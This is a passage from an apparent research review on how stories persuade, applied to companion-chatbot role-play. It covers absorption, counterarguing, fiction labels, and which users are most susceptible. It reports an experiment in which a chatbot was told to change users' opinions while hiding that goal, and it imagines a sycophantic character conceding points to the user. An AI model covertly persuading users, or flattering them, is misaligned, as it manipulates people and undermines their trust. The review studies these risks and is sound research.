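The overall effect is even smaller for health messages. Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of .063 with attitudes, intentions and behaviour, or roughly 0.13 standard deviations. Stories that encouraged prevention or early detection had a significant effect, but stories that encouraged people to give something up, such as smoking, did not. Audio and video stories also had a significant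 effect, while printed ones did not. However, Braddock and Dillard found no difference between media, and a later meta-analysis of health stories for African-American women, cited by Green and Appel, found print and video about equally persuasive. Given these mixed results, the finding on print is not enough to conclude that text is harmless.

A change in belief may also have little effect on behaviour. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, report an average correlation of .17 between beliefs and behaviour. Beliefs about the outcome of an action, such as a vaccine causing side effects, correlate more strongly with behaviour than beliefs about whether something exists. If this pattern holds for role-play, a session that persuades someone that a herb cures migraine is more likely to affect what she does than one that persuades her that ghosts are real.

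### Does the change last?

Appel and Richter changed the setting of *The Kidnapping* to Heidelberg and added a love story. Their 19-page version contained eight true claims and eight false ones, including the false claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Fifty-eight people read it and 23 read an unrelated story. Half of the participants answered questions about the claims straight away, and the other half answered them two weeks later.

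On a nine-point scale, people who had read a false claim agreed with the truth 0.34 points less than the control group immediately afterward, and 0.61 points less two weeks later. Appel and Richter had predicted this increase, which is called a sleeper effect. Reading true claims made no significant difference at either time, presumably because most people already believed them.

The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than those two numbers make it look. Different people answered at the two times, so Appel and Richter did not observe anyone's belief growing. Their significant result was that the gap between true and false claims widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points. About a third of that widening came from the true claims, where agreement rose from 0.00 to 0.15 points above the control group. For false claims alone, the growth was 0.27 points, about one and a half times its standard error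 (a measure of how much the figure would vary by chance). A difference usually must be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.

The evidence that the effect lasted is much stronger. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the difference will shrink, and there was no sign of that. But Appel and Richter acknowledge that their experiment gives no information about the process. It can't show that the more absorbed readers were the ones whose beliefs stayed changed.

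Other studies support lasting effects more than growing ones. Green and Appel cite several in which attitudes stayed changed, but their example of a sleeper effect is still this one experiment from 2007. Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis covered 14 studies, with 2,834 people measured immediately and 2,459 after a delay. It does not settle the matter, because it compared stories with non-narrative messages, while Appel and Richter compared their story with an unrelated one. Both results can be correct, because a false claim in a story may still affect beliefs after two weeks, and the same claim in a leaflet may do so just as much.

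### Stories that failed to persuade

In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) tested whether an episode of *The X-Files* could make people more suspicious of governments. In the episode, a secret elite uses alien technology to take over the United States. The researchers asked 78 Belgians how far they agreed with three claims from the plot, such as that some groups possess very advanced secret military technology. Thirty-seven answered after watching the 44-minute episode, and 41 answered before watching it.

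The people who had already watched the episode agreed slightly less, averaging 4.35 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.83, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second study, 166 people in Britain read a summary and watched the last eight minutes, and the two groups again gave similar answers. Combining both studies, Nera and colleagues calculated that the results were 20 times more likely if the episode had no effect than if it made people more conspiracist.

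Nera and colleagues suggest that the aliens made the plot too implausible, that many people look down on conspiracy theories, and that the characters gave poor arguments. They contrast the episode with Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, which did change viewers' beliefs about the Kennedy assassination in an earlier experiment. *JFK* has no aliens, and Stone presented it as the product of serious investigation. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that a story's plausibility and arguments matter, which the original theory of transportation barely addresses.

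The result is stronger evidence against the general claim that stories persuade than against the narrower claim about absorption. Nera and colleagues did not use the Transportation Scale. Viewers enjoyed the episode and paid attention, but in the first study they averaged only 3.55 out of 7 for identification with a character. An experiment in which people became deeply absorbed and still did not change their beliefs would be better evidence against the narrower claim.

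The one clear relationship ran the other way. In both studies, people already inclined to believe in conspiracies enjoyed the episode more, and in the second study this was because they found it more plausible and coherent. The same could easily happen with a chatbot. Someone who suspects the government is watching her might enjoy a spy role-play more, spend more evenings on it and report more absorption, without the story changing her mind about anything.

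Results on false facts are a more direct problem for the theory. In *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, Fazio, Dolan and Marsh (2015) start from two opposite predictions. Transportation theory implies that absorbed readers will overlook errors. But people following a story concentrate on how its events fit together, and may not take in a stray detail well enough to remember it. Fazio and colleagues found no relation between how transported readers were and how many false facts they picked up.

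Green and Appel report a similar finding by Dahlstrom (2012). Readers were more likely to believe a statement if it affected the plot, for example by making another character change course, and the effect was still present two weeks later. Transportation did not change this effect. Green and Appel now suggest that transportation may not be the main mechanism when a story persuades through explicit claims, such as lines of dialogue. It may matter more when readers draw a lesson from events, such as concluding from a child's murder that malls are dangerous.

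Maren's remark that betrayed people always end up betraying someone else is an explicit claim in dialogue, so the user's absorption may matter less than the theory predicts. If the user pays the ferryman early because of the remark and he turns out to be plotting against her, the remark has shaped the plot, and Dahlstrom's results suggest that she will find it more believable. Even if Maren had said nothing, the user might draw the same lesson from the ferryman's treachery, and absorption would be most likely to make a difference in that case.

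Stories can also fail to change beliefs on subjects where people already have firm opinions. Nera and colleagues describe an experiment by Slater and colleagues in which an episode of *Law and Order* increased support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for gay marriage. Slater and colleagues thought it was then too prominent an issue in American politics for one film to shift opinions.

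### Why calling a story fiction changes little

Green and Brock told some readers that the story of Katie's murder came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. These descriptions had no consistent effect on how absorbed readers were or what they believed afterwards.

One simple explanation is that people ignored the label. In the first experiment, 32 of the 97 readers gave the wrong source or said they didn't know it. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock made readers of "Two Were Left" circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they began, then told them the correct answer. Afterwards, only one of the 84 people in the fiction group got it wrong, but the label still made no significant difference to transportation or belief.

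With about 80 people per group, however, that experiment could detect only fairly large differences. The story as a whole had shifted beliefs by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the word "fiction" had halved this shift, the experiment would probably not have detected the difference. The better reason to think that labels do little is that neither label consistently had the larger effect across the four experiments. Among readers of the murder story who remembered its source correctly, for instance, the fiction group thought violence more common in the first experiment, while the nonfiction group was somewhat keener to restrict psychiatric patients in the third.

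One likely reason is that the label "fiction" gives readers very little information about any particular claim. They know that a novelist can invent a detective and still be right about the streets of Paris. They can infer from the label that Katie may never have existed, but not that malls are safe. In *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, a literary scholar doubts whether giving the same text two labels properly tests fact against fiction, because the murder story was true and read like a true story whichever magazine it was said to have come from.

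People also seem to generalise from stories even when warned not to. Green and Appel describe a 1999 experiment in which Strange and Leung told some readers that a story about a student leaving high school was not a typical case. The story still influenced those readers' beliefs about why students drop out.

A fiction label may have even less effect because readers misremember it. The most common mistake among Green and Brock's readers was to remember the fictional version as true. Green and Brock suggest that readers judged the story real because the vivid images they remembered from it resembled memories of real events.

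Labeling a story as fact or fiction can still affect how people approach it. In one study that Green and Appel cite, people expected nonfiction to be more trustworthy and fiction to be more entertaining. In another, calling a story factual made some readers examine its arguments more critically. A "fiction" label may even make readers less critical if they take it to mean that there is nothing to check.

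Getting readers to use what they already know appears to work better than labeling a story as fiction. In Rapp, Hinze and Kohlhepp (2014), people who corrected inaccuracies as they read later made substantially fewer mistakes based on the text. This takes much more effort than noticing the word "fiction" on the first page, since readers have to find each false claim and remember what is true. It can only help with claims they know enough to correct.

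## Evidence that absorbed readers argue back less

Transportation theory predicts that absorbed readers will rarely stop to correct a text, and that their beliefs will change because they raise fewer objections. Studies suggest that absorbed readers do object slightly less, but there is much less evidence that this is why their beliefs change.

### How researchers measure counterarguing

Most counterarguing is silent, so researchers have to ask people about it or look for indirect signs of it. In thought-listing, people write down what went through their minds as they read, and coders sort the thoughts into favourable and unfavourable ones. This suits a speech or an advertisement, but Green and Brock could not code what readers wrote about the story of Katie's murder, because most of it was emotional or about the story as a whole. A list without objections is also weak evidence that the reader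 had none, since they may have forgotten one by the end.

Rating scales are more common. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked people how much they agreed with three statements, including "I argued against my conversation partner's points in my head." Such scales are quick to use and easy to compare, but they barely distinguish arguing against a message from disagreeing with it. Someone who has opposed a policy for years will probably report arguing with a message in favour of it, even if she hardly thought about the message. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, found correlations of −.66, −.88 and −.72 between counterarguing and support for the policies in their messages, and at −.88 the two sets of questions measure nearly the same thing.

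Green and Brock invented another method, called "Pinocchio circling". After reading, people go back through the text and circle false notes, meaning anything that contradicts a fact or doesn't make sense. This links each doubt to a particular line. But it doesn't record what readers found convincing, and the task prompts them to look for errors they might not have noticed otherwise.

### Circling false notes in the murder story

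Green and Brock used the method in their second experiment, in which 69 students read about Katie's murder. The more absorbed half circled an average of 4.13 passages (6.71 lines of text), and the less absorbed half circled 10.52 (17.22 lines). The differences in passages and lines were both statistically significant, but only narrowly. Individual counts ranged from 0 to 48, so a few very suspicious readers could account for much of the gap.

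The circling is only indirect evidence of whether readers objected to the story's claims. A reader could find every line believable and still reject the idea that psychiatric patients need restrictions, or circle a clumsy piece of dialogue and accept the idea anyway. Readers also did the circling last, after a long series of questionnaires. An absorbed reader may have had doubts while reading but felt reluctant to criticize a story that had moved her.

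Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a detail that seems false can break a reader's absorption. Random assignment might have settled this. Green and Brock again varied the reading instructions (immersion, plain attention or looking for hard words), but the instructions had only a marginal effect on transportation and no significant effect on circling. Several students told to look for hard words said they couldn't because they got caught up in the story. Green and Brock also had too few readers to test whether having fewer doubts explained the differences in belief.

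One result does favour their theory. Students who generally enjoy thinking hard circled no more than the others, so absorbed readers probably didn't circle less just because they were less critical in general. But with 69 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Small effects in the pooled studies

Ratcliff and Sun's (2020) meta-analysis of the later research, *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, looked at resistance in general, which includes counterarguing but also anger, belittling the message and feeling that it threatens one's freedom to choose. In nine experiments that compared stories with non-narrative messages, stories produced slightly less resistance (0.21 standard deviations). Green and Appel note that the difference held even when a story was obviously meant to persuade.

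Ratcliff and Sun also combined 25 studies of how resistance varies with engagement in a story, and found a correlation of −.13.

A link that weak between absorption and resistance can't explain much of the relation between absorption and belief. Xu and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which transportation correlates at .32 or .33 with story-consistent beliefs, attitudes and intentions. Suppose resistance correlates with belief at −.7, a generous figure given how much the counterarguing scales overlap with plain disagreement. Resistance would then account for about .13 × .7 = .09 of the correlation, less than a third of the total. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different studies and a noisy measure of resistance would make the link look weaker than it is. Still, most of the relation probably comes from something else, such as vivid images, fondness for the characters,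 or having agreed with the story to begin with.

### Does less counterarguing carry the belief change?

Xu and colleagues tested this by giving the same two messages to three groups of Americans. One message was a story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare. The other was an argument for childcare policies with no characters. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, with the story first and the plain message second.

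| Group | Counterarguing | Transportation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,747 adults, roughly matched to the US population | 3.05 v 2.83 | 5.07 v 5.21 |
| 297 state legislators | 3.45 v 2.93 | 4.81 v 4.82 |
| 500 online volunteers | 2.63 v 2.73 (not significant) | 5.30 v 4.95 |

The story made the general public argue back more and absorbed them slightly less, yet it increased support for the policies among people who had opposed them beforehand. In the mediation analysis, the extra counterarguing lowered support by 0.15 points, while the rest of the story's effect raised it by 0.24. The story must have persuaded people by some means other than reducing counterarguing.

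The legislators also argued more, and the story made them less willing to push for the policies. This effect apparently came from Republicans who already opposed the policies. Childcare was being debated in most states at the time, so they would have had objections ready. This fits the view that people reject what they read when they know enough to do so. Only the online volunteers became more absorbed in the story than in the plain message, and even they did not argue significantly less.

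However, the transportation scale may have measured interest in the topic as much as absorption in a story. Xu and colleagues replaced "story" with "message" in the questions so that both groups could answer them, and a text about childcare policy then scored above 5 out of 7 among the general public. They also measured absorption and counterarguing in the same questionnaire, so they could not tell which came first.

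### Why a story can weaken a good argument

A story that reduces counterarguing doesn't always persuade more. Krause and Rucker (2020), in *Strategic Storytelling*, report three experiments in which putting facts into a story sometimes made them more persuasive and sometimes less. According to Green and Appel's summary, stories make readers process arguments less in general. This helps weak arguments, because readers miss their flaws, and hurts strong ones, because readers miss their strengths.

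Suppose one person recommends a herb because her cousin felt better after taking it, and another recommends it because it worked in a large trial. In a leaflet, most readers would see that the trial is much better evidence. In a novel, in a scene where a child is sick and snow has delayed the doctor, they may give the two about the same weight. The story would then have made the weak evidence more persuasive and the strong evidence less so. In a role-play session, Maren's claim that betrayed people always betray others should also become more persuasive, since her only evidence is one ferryman.

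Krause and Rucker's result also makes counterarguing a poor test between the two theories of persuasion, because both predict fewer objections. Under the elaboration likelihood model, which Krause and Rucker use, anything that stops people thinking about a message should reduce their objections to its weak arguments. A better test would also count favourable thoughts. Green and Brock themselves suggested asking readers to circle "true notes", the parts they found especially compelling.

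Some evidence suggests that readers can be absorbed in a story and still scrutinize its claims. Krause-Galoni and Rucker, in *Fact versus Fiction*, studied advertisements that told a story and also made arguments for a product. Readers thought more about the arguments when they were grouped together than when they were scattered through the story, and were no less transported. This counts against the idea that absorbed readers have no attention to spare for judging claims, though they may need the story to slow down briefly to do so.

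### Arguing with a character, or finding the story corny

A viewer watching a drama about drunk driving may think "you're in no state to drive" as the hero picks up his keys. She is counterarguing against the hero, but she agrees with the film's message. Green and Appel describe work by Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2011) that makes this distinction. A scale that only measures whether she argued with what she saw would count her as resisting the film.

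People can also resist a story without objecting to anything in it. Appel and colleagues found that people who thought story-based advertisements were cheesy or oversentimental were less transported by them. They call this affective resistance. For example, a viewer may find a grandmother's death in an insurance advertisement too sentimental without finding a flaw in any claim about insurance. Similarly, a user who finds Maren's declarations embarrassing may be hard to persuade even if she never disputes them, so counting the user's objections would not detect her resistance.

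### Warnings that someone is trying to persuade you

Warning people that a story is meant to persuade them can make the story less effective. Green and Appel report that in Appel's 2022 research on advertisements, this was partly because the warning apparently made the ads seem cornier, apart from any loss of absorption.

Letting people practise their objections beforehand is a stronger measure than only warning them that they may need some. In "prebunking", which Lee and Albarracín compare to vaccination, people first see a weakened version of a false message and get a chance to argue against it.

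To test a warning, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 adults in Britain discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to win them over with facts and to hide that goal. A third of the participants saw no label, a third saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, and a third saw the same notice plus the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and the chatbot's actual instructions. The chatbot was the same for everyone.

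The AI notice made no meaningful difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without it and 13.1 points with it, and 98% of the people who saw no notice already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Adding the warning cut the rise to 6.3 points. People who saw the warning also reported more counterarguing than those who saw only the notice, by about half a point on a seven-point scale (0.31 standard deviations), but they were not significantly angrier.

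The experiment can't show that the extra counterarguing protected participants from persuasion, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured counterarguing after attitudes. People who hadn't changed their minds may have described themselves as having argued for that reason. Existing opinions also affected counterarguing more than the warning did. Someone who started out 50 points less favourable to the policy scored about one point higher on counterarguing.

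The warning would be hard to copy in a role-play session. The chatbot in the experiment had a position to defend, so a warning could disclose its intent to persuade. In the role-play, nobody instructed the model to convince anyone that betrayed people become betrayers. It generated the line because it suited the scene, so an honest notice about Maren's instructions would not cover it.

### When the reader can answer

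A reader can object to a novel only in her head or in the margin, whereas a chat user has to write something every minute or so. This probably restores some of the counterarguing that a story suppresses. Each turn interrupts the story and gives the user time to remember what she knows. If she types "my uncle was betrayed and he's the kindest man I know", she has thought of a counterexample and put it into words, which should make it easier to recall later. The chatbot is also likely to concede, and a sycophantic Maren might well agree that the uncle proves her wrong. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people took part in an experiment on debates with an opinionated model, and the model's stated position shifted much more than theirs did.

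Some people do resist in conversation. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* examines transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Resistance was central for those most invested in a theory. But they were defending beliefs they cared about, and few companion chatbot users have a settled view of betrayal to defend.

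In the opposite case, an objection made in character becomes part of the plot. Suppose the user has the mapmaker say, "I was betrayed once, and I never betrayed anyone." The model could have Maren smile and answer, "Not yet." The objection then creates suspense, and if the mapmaker later abandons a friend, the user will have helped write the scene that proves Maren right. Anyone counting objections in the transcript would record this exchange as resistance, even though the story was becoming more persuasive.

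Green and Appel describe an experiment by Huang and Green in which a story about COVID-19 vaccination for African-American readers was more persuasive when the narrator began as a sceptic and changed her mind than when she favoured the vaccine from the start. In a role-play session, the user can end up playing a character who makes the same change.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tried something similar in conversation. One AI agent argued for a change in habits, while a second, called Yuu, joined the user's side of the discussion, raised counter-arguments, and then either accepted the advice or didn't. As the title indicates, people tended to be persuaded when Yuu was. Raising an objection and then dropping it may therefore make a claim more persuasive than if no one had objected. But Yuu was a separate character, and a user who speaks for the mapmaker may be more attached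 to her own objections.

The available studies of counterarguing don't cover role-play, so we don't know which of these effects is larger in companion chats. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment comes closest, and it suggests that people don't necessarily argue back when they can. They searched the chats for phrases such as "not convinced" and "I disagree", and found at least one in the messages of only 10% of participants. The share was 7.1% without any label and 15.5% with the warning. The search would miss a polite objection such as "but who would pay for it?", so the true figure is probably higher. Even so, people seem to have kept most of their objections to themselves, as readers do. This chatbot argued from evidence, and users may be even less inclined to interrupt a good scene.

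Conversation also does not seem to make political messages much weaker or stronger overall. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports research in which in-depth conversations with a chatbot worked no better than a single basic argument. Perhaps replying changes little, or perhaps people object more in conversation and the chatbot's answers offset their objections.

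People can also object to a story they are helping to write and still be influenced by it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites, while a model suggested how to continue. When asked what hadn't worked, some said the scenario was implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, yet attitudes changed more there. People accepted only 4,068 of the model's 23,496 suggestions, and how much of its text they accepted was unrelated to their attitudes afterwards.

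These comparisons are loose, since the two experiments differed in other ways and neither included a counterarguing scale. But early testers quickly noticed and objected when they typed "I was" and the model completed the sentence with a feeling they didn't have. Ashkinaze and colleagues received so many complaints that they told the model to stop describing what users thought or felt.

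## Who is most easily absorbed and persuaded

Becoming absorbed in a story, changing one's mind and choosing long role-play sessions are separate, and a trait that predicts one may not predict the others. One user may cry over Maren's past without forming any new belief about betrayal. Another may half-watch television while typing, yet come to believe that betrayed people betray others. A third may spend three hours a night in Orrowmere because she has nobody else to talk to. Psychologists know most about absorption.

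### Measuring transportability

Researchers usually measure transportability, the lasting tendency to become absorbed in stories, with a 20-item questionnaire that Dal Cin, Zanna and Fong published in 2004. Its items are about reading in general, for example "I can easily envision the events in the story". In *The dimensionality and cross-cultural invariance of narrative transportability* (2026), Malecki, Green and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 8,814 people in 50 countries and Hong Kong. They dropped five items that fitted poorly with the rest and found that the other 15 fell into four groups: getting mentally involved in the story, imagining what characters think and feel, seeing vivid images, and connecting the story to one's own life. People who score high on one group usually score high on the others (correlations of .74 to .87).

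One of the scale's 15 items is a statement that stories often change how the person sees things. This is a problem for any study that uses the scale to predict persuasion, because people who agree with that item are already reporting that stories influence them.

Comparing countries is also difficult. The Indonesian, Malay, Korean and Thai versions worked somewhat differently from the others, and three items containing the word "easily" seemed to vary in meaning between languages. A lower average in Seoul than in Warsaw might therefore reflect differences in wording more than differences between readers.

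*The Narrative Engageability Scale* (Bilandzic, Sukalla and colleagues, 2019) introduced a 12-item alternative to the older questionnaire, with items about films and television. After correction for measurement error, the two correlated at .99, so they measure the same thing. One part of the new scale covers how easily people accept unrealistic stories. High scorers would presumably accept Orrowmere's dragons, but accepting a dragon in a scene is very different from believing its claims about medicine.

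### How much depends on the person

Some people are consistently more absorbed in stories than others, but much of a person's absorption score depends on the story and the circumstances in which she reads it. Gnambs and colleagues (2014) used latent state-trait analysis, which separates what is stable in a person's scores from what changes with the occasion. According to Green and Appel, the stable part was noteworthy but smaller than in similar analyses of extraversion.

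Questionnaires may also miss some of the stable differences in how easily people are absorbed. In *Differential effects of film genre on viewers' absorption, identification, and enjoyment*, Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues showed the same people a scene from an emotional family film and an action chase scene. Those who were more absorbed in one clip tended to be more absorbed in the other, but scores on a short transportability scale did not explain this consistency.

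Black and colleagues (2022) had more success with excerpts from a novel. They measured transportability and imaginative engagement, which is the tendency to imagine actively while reading. Part of their imaginative engagement questionnaire is called "coauthoring", which makes it a promising measure for role-play, where the user is a co-author. Green and Appel report that the two traits together explained 29.4% of the variance in readers' absorption scores, equivalent to a correlation of about .54, which is high for personality research.

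The trait questionnaire probably predicts absorption partly because it asks nearly the same question as the Transportation Scale. The questionnaire includes "I get mentally involved in the story", and the scale includes "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Someone who thinks of herself as a keen reader may agree with both, whatever happened while she was reading. The result shows that people can predict their own absorption fairly well, but not what makes them absorbed.

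### Emotion, thinking and empathy

Broader traits explain more. One is need for affect, a person's tendency to seek out or avoid emotional situations. People who seek them out are more easily absorbed, while avoiding them matters less. In Bilandzic and colleagues' data, engageability correlated at .38 with seeking out emotion and at .06 with avoiding it.

Appel and Richter (2010) linked need for affect to persuasion by comparing an emotional story with a less emotional one. Green and Appel report that people with a higher need for affect were more absorbed, which made the emotional version more persuasive to them. If role-play works the same way, a user who enjoys strong feelings would be more open to influence when Maren is weeping than when she is counting salt cubes.

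People who enjoy hard thinking, a trait called need for cognition, usually become more absorbed in stories than other people do, especially when there are distractions. The medium also matters. In a 2008 study by Green and colleagues, people who enjoyed thinking were more absorbed in print and less absorbed in film. Companion chats are mostly text, so users who like puzzles and debates may be more likely to become engrossed in them.

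The fantasy scale, part of a common empathy questionnaire, measures how readily people become involved with fictional characters. It predicts absorption, but Malecki and colleagues point out that it correlates so strongly with transportability that the two probably measure much the same thing. Other kinds of empathy, such as concern for people in trouble, correlate more moderately with transportability.

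Knowing something about a story's subject can also make people more absorbed in it. In a 2004 study by Green, readers who had gay friends or relatives, or who knew about university fraternities, were more absorbed in a story about both subjects. Knowledge may therefore not always protect people from a story's influence. A nurse may be more absorbed than most people in a hospital role-play, but also quicker to notice a wrong dose.

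### Mental images

Readers have to imagine scenes that a film would show them. Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, tested who benefits from this difference. They first asked 77 people to imagine things such as a hazy sunrise and rate how clearly they saw them. About a week later, each person either read or watched excerpts from three Disney stories.

The table shows estimated absorption on a scale from 1 to 7 for people one standard deviation below and above the average for imagery.

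| Ability to form mental images | Text | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.19 | 5.31 |
| Strong | 5.60 | 5.09 |

People with weak mental imagery were much more absorbed in the films than in the text. For those with strong imagery, the difference was not statistically significant. Identification with the heroines followed the same pattern.

Scores for text and film may not be comparable. *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives* reports that when 125 people read or watched the same story, the items on Green and Brock's original scale grouped differently for the two formats. Isberner and colleagues used a shorter version, which may or may not share this weakness. An earlier experiment also found no effect of imagery ability, though it used a cruder measure.

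If the result holds for companion chats, people who struggle to picture a scene will be less absorbed in plain text. Adding images of Maren and the ferry should absorb those users more but make little difference to people who already imagine the river clearly.

### Who changes their mind

The clearest evidence that stories persuade some people more than others comes from two experiments that Philip Mazzocco and Melanie Green describe in The Jury Expert (2011), a magazine for trial lawyers. In the first, 137 students read about a teenager whose friend had recently come out as gay. The story made attitudes towards homosexuality more favourable only among highly transportable readers, meaning those who are easily absorbed in stories.

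Mazzocco, Green and their colleagues tested whether those readers were easy to persuade by any means. They gave 298 white participants either a story supporting affirmative action or a list of arguments with the same themes. The story persuaded more than the arguments did, but again only among highly transportable people. Need for cognition made no difference to how well the story worked. Empathy with the characters appeared to explain the effect, but this was a mediation result, which doesn't prove that empathy caused the change.

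Both experiments measured attitudes on subjects people often feel strongly about. Bilandzic and colleagues instead measured beliefs, in an experiment where 339 students watched about 20 minutes of the crime series *CSI*. Engageability changed how much the programme affected story-consistent beliefs.

These results don't show whether transportability, the tendency to become absorbed in stories, affects persuasion once someone is already absorbed. Highly transportable people may change their minds more only because they become absorbed more often. To test this, researchers would have to compare people who differ in transportability but were equally absorbed in the same story.

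Traits that predict absorption don't always predict persuasion. In Isberner and colleagues' first experiment, neither overall empathy nor fantasy scale scores significantly changed how much the heroines' confidence affected the audience's own. The results were clearer for absorption itself. Highly absorbed people's belief in their own ability to cope rose by 0.33 points after stories about strong heroines and fell by 0.05 after stories about passive ones, while the least absorbed people showed no significant difference. However, the overall test of absorption's effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .068), and 77 people is a small sample for detecting such patterns.

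### Loneliness and the limits of the self

In 2014 Michael Slater and colleagues proposed that people are drawn to stories partly because stories give them a rest from being themselves. People have only one life, and it takes effort to control their impulses, meet other people's expectations and live with their failures. In a story they can be brave, or married to someone else, without the consequences. The theory predicts that stories will be most absorbing when being oneself takes the most effort, for instance after a day of holding back one's opinions at work.

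In 2015, Johnson, Ewoldsen and Slater gave people a task meant to wear down their self-control before they read a story, and reported that these people became more absorbed. The finding needs caution because the idea that self-control runs down with use is itself in doubt. When 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on it in 2016, with about 2,000 participants, they found almost no effect. Tired people may still be more drawn to stories, but a short laboratory task probably doesn't reproduce the tiredness that builds up over a bad week.

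Loneliness is the feeling of having too little companionship, while the need to belong is how strongly a person wants close relationships. A woman with many friends can have a strong need to belong without being lonely. Stories may partly satisfy the need to belong. Green and Appel describe research in which readers come to feel part of a group in the story, such as a community of vampires, and suggest that this can improve their mood. In a 2009 study by Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, people said that they turned to favourite television programmes when they felt lonely and that they felt less lonely while watching.

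That evidence is about why people choose a story, and it doesn't show that lonely people become more absorbed once it starts. Bilandzic and colleagues cite another 2009 study, by Greenwood and Long, in which more transportable people also felt more involved with a favourite character or media personality. A lonely person might want Maren's company and skip the adventures.

Loneliness could still matter a great deal if it leads people to spend more time in these chats. Suppose a lonely user is no more absorbed or persuaded in each session than anyone else, but plays five evenings a week instead of one. She will come across about five times as many claims about love, trust and betrayal, all from the same character, so her beliefs could change more overall.

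### Age

Much of the research on absorption has studied university students. The *CSI* viewers, for example, were 22 on average. There is less evidence on adolescents, whom much of the worry about companion apps concerns.

Malecki and colleagues surveyed only adults, aged 18 to 73. They cite a study in which Jensen and colleagues gave a version of the questionnaire to 136 American children aged 9 to 13 and found that more transportable children were more likely to read for pleasure. This suggests that the trait can be measured by that age and affects which children seek out stories, but it doesn't show whether a 15-year-old is more easily absorbed than a 40-year-old.

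Adolescents could be either more or less susceptible than adults. They have less experience against which to check claims about relationships, so they may reject fewer of them. But if familiarity with a subject increases absorption, a divorced 40-year-old may find a story about betrayal more gripping than would a teenager who has never been in a relationship. Finding that teenagers use companion apps more would not show which group is more susceptible, since they might do so for reasons unrelated to how stories affect them.

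### What a trait says about one user

Suppose the 29.4% figure from novel readers also applied to role-play. A user who scored one standard deviation above average on the best combination of the two traits would probably be more absorbed than the average user, but she would still have about a one-in-four chance of being less absorbed.

Predicting her beliefs is much harder. Across studies, absorption correlates with story-consistent responses at about .32. If the traits affect belief only through absorption, their correlation with belief would be about .54 × .32 = .17. Her chance of ending up with more story-consistent beliefs than the average user would be only about 57%. A company could use trait scores to estimate which groups of users are more at risk, but not to identify which individuals will change their minds. The scores also don't measure vulnerability to psychosis.

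The calculation also assumes that each increase in absorption adds the same amount of persuasion. Bilandzic and Busselle have suggested that absorption may instead only need to reach a threshold for a story to have its effect. A highly transportable person would reach it with almost any competent story, so being even more transportable would make no difference. A less transportable person might reach it only with an exceptionally good story.

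High transportability may also produce no lasting change in belief, because someone who is easily persuaded by one story can be persuaded back by the next. After a story about a treacherous ferryman, a user might trust betrayed people less. A month later she might play a story in which a betrayed soldier stays loyal, and return to her earlier view. A researcher who compared her beliefs at the start and end of the year would find no change. Such a reversal is more likely for someone who reads widely than for a companion chat user who keeps returning to one character and steers the plot towards what she already likes.

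Of the traits discussed here, surveys of chatbot users have measured only loneliness, as in the Gallup study of young people. Research on transportability, need for affect and imagery ability has dealt mainly with readers and viewers. The result closest to role-play comes from video games. Malecki and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Christy and Fox in which more transportable players identified more with their own character in games that told a story.

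## Evidence from games, live role-play and long-running serials

In role-play with a companion, users decide what their character does and write its lines. The companion's character replies to them and returns in later sessions. Printed stories have none of these features, but other kinds of entertainment have some of them. Video game players act in the story, live role-players also make up their own lines, and soap opera fans follow the same characters for years.

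| In a role-play session | Why belief might change more | Why it might change less | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user acts | She may infer her views from what she does | Deciding and typing interrupt the story | Avatars, live role-play |
| The user helps write the plot | She finds her own arguments convincing | She can steer towards what she already thinks | Interactive stories, arguing in role |
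| The character speaks to her directly | The story connects with her own life | Her own experience may contradict it | A radio serial that resembled its listeners' past |
| The character responds | It feels like company | She can object, and the character may give in | Characters controlled by people or by computers |
| The story has no fixed ending | The same ideas keep coming back | No outcome proves anyone right | Serials, heavy television viewing |

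Theory gives reasons in both directions for every difference, so only measurements can show which effect is larger.

### Letting the audience choose

In a 2020 online experiment with 134 people, Oh, Lim and Hwang added interactive features to a story about obesity in the United States. The interactive version made people feel more strongly that the story responded to their actions. People who felt this more strongly were more absorbed, and those who were more absorbed held beliefs more consistent with the story.

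Transportation theory would predict this, but only the evidence for the first step in the chain comes from comparing versions of the story. The evidence for the other steps is correlational.

Giving people choices doesn't always help. In another experiment, 216 people read a story about depression, and some of them could make decisions for the main character. They learned no more than those who read it without choices. Perhaps stopping to decide broke their absorption, or perhaps the choices didn't matter much to them.

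Interactive stories also differ from role-play in who controls the message. The writer of a branching story prepares every branch, so the reader gets the lesson about obesity whichever options they pick. In role-play, a user who dislikes Maren's remark about betrayal can have the ferryman turn out to be loyal.

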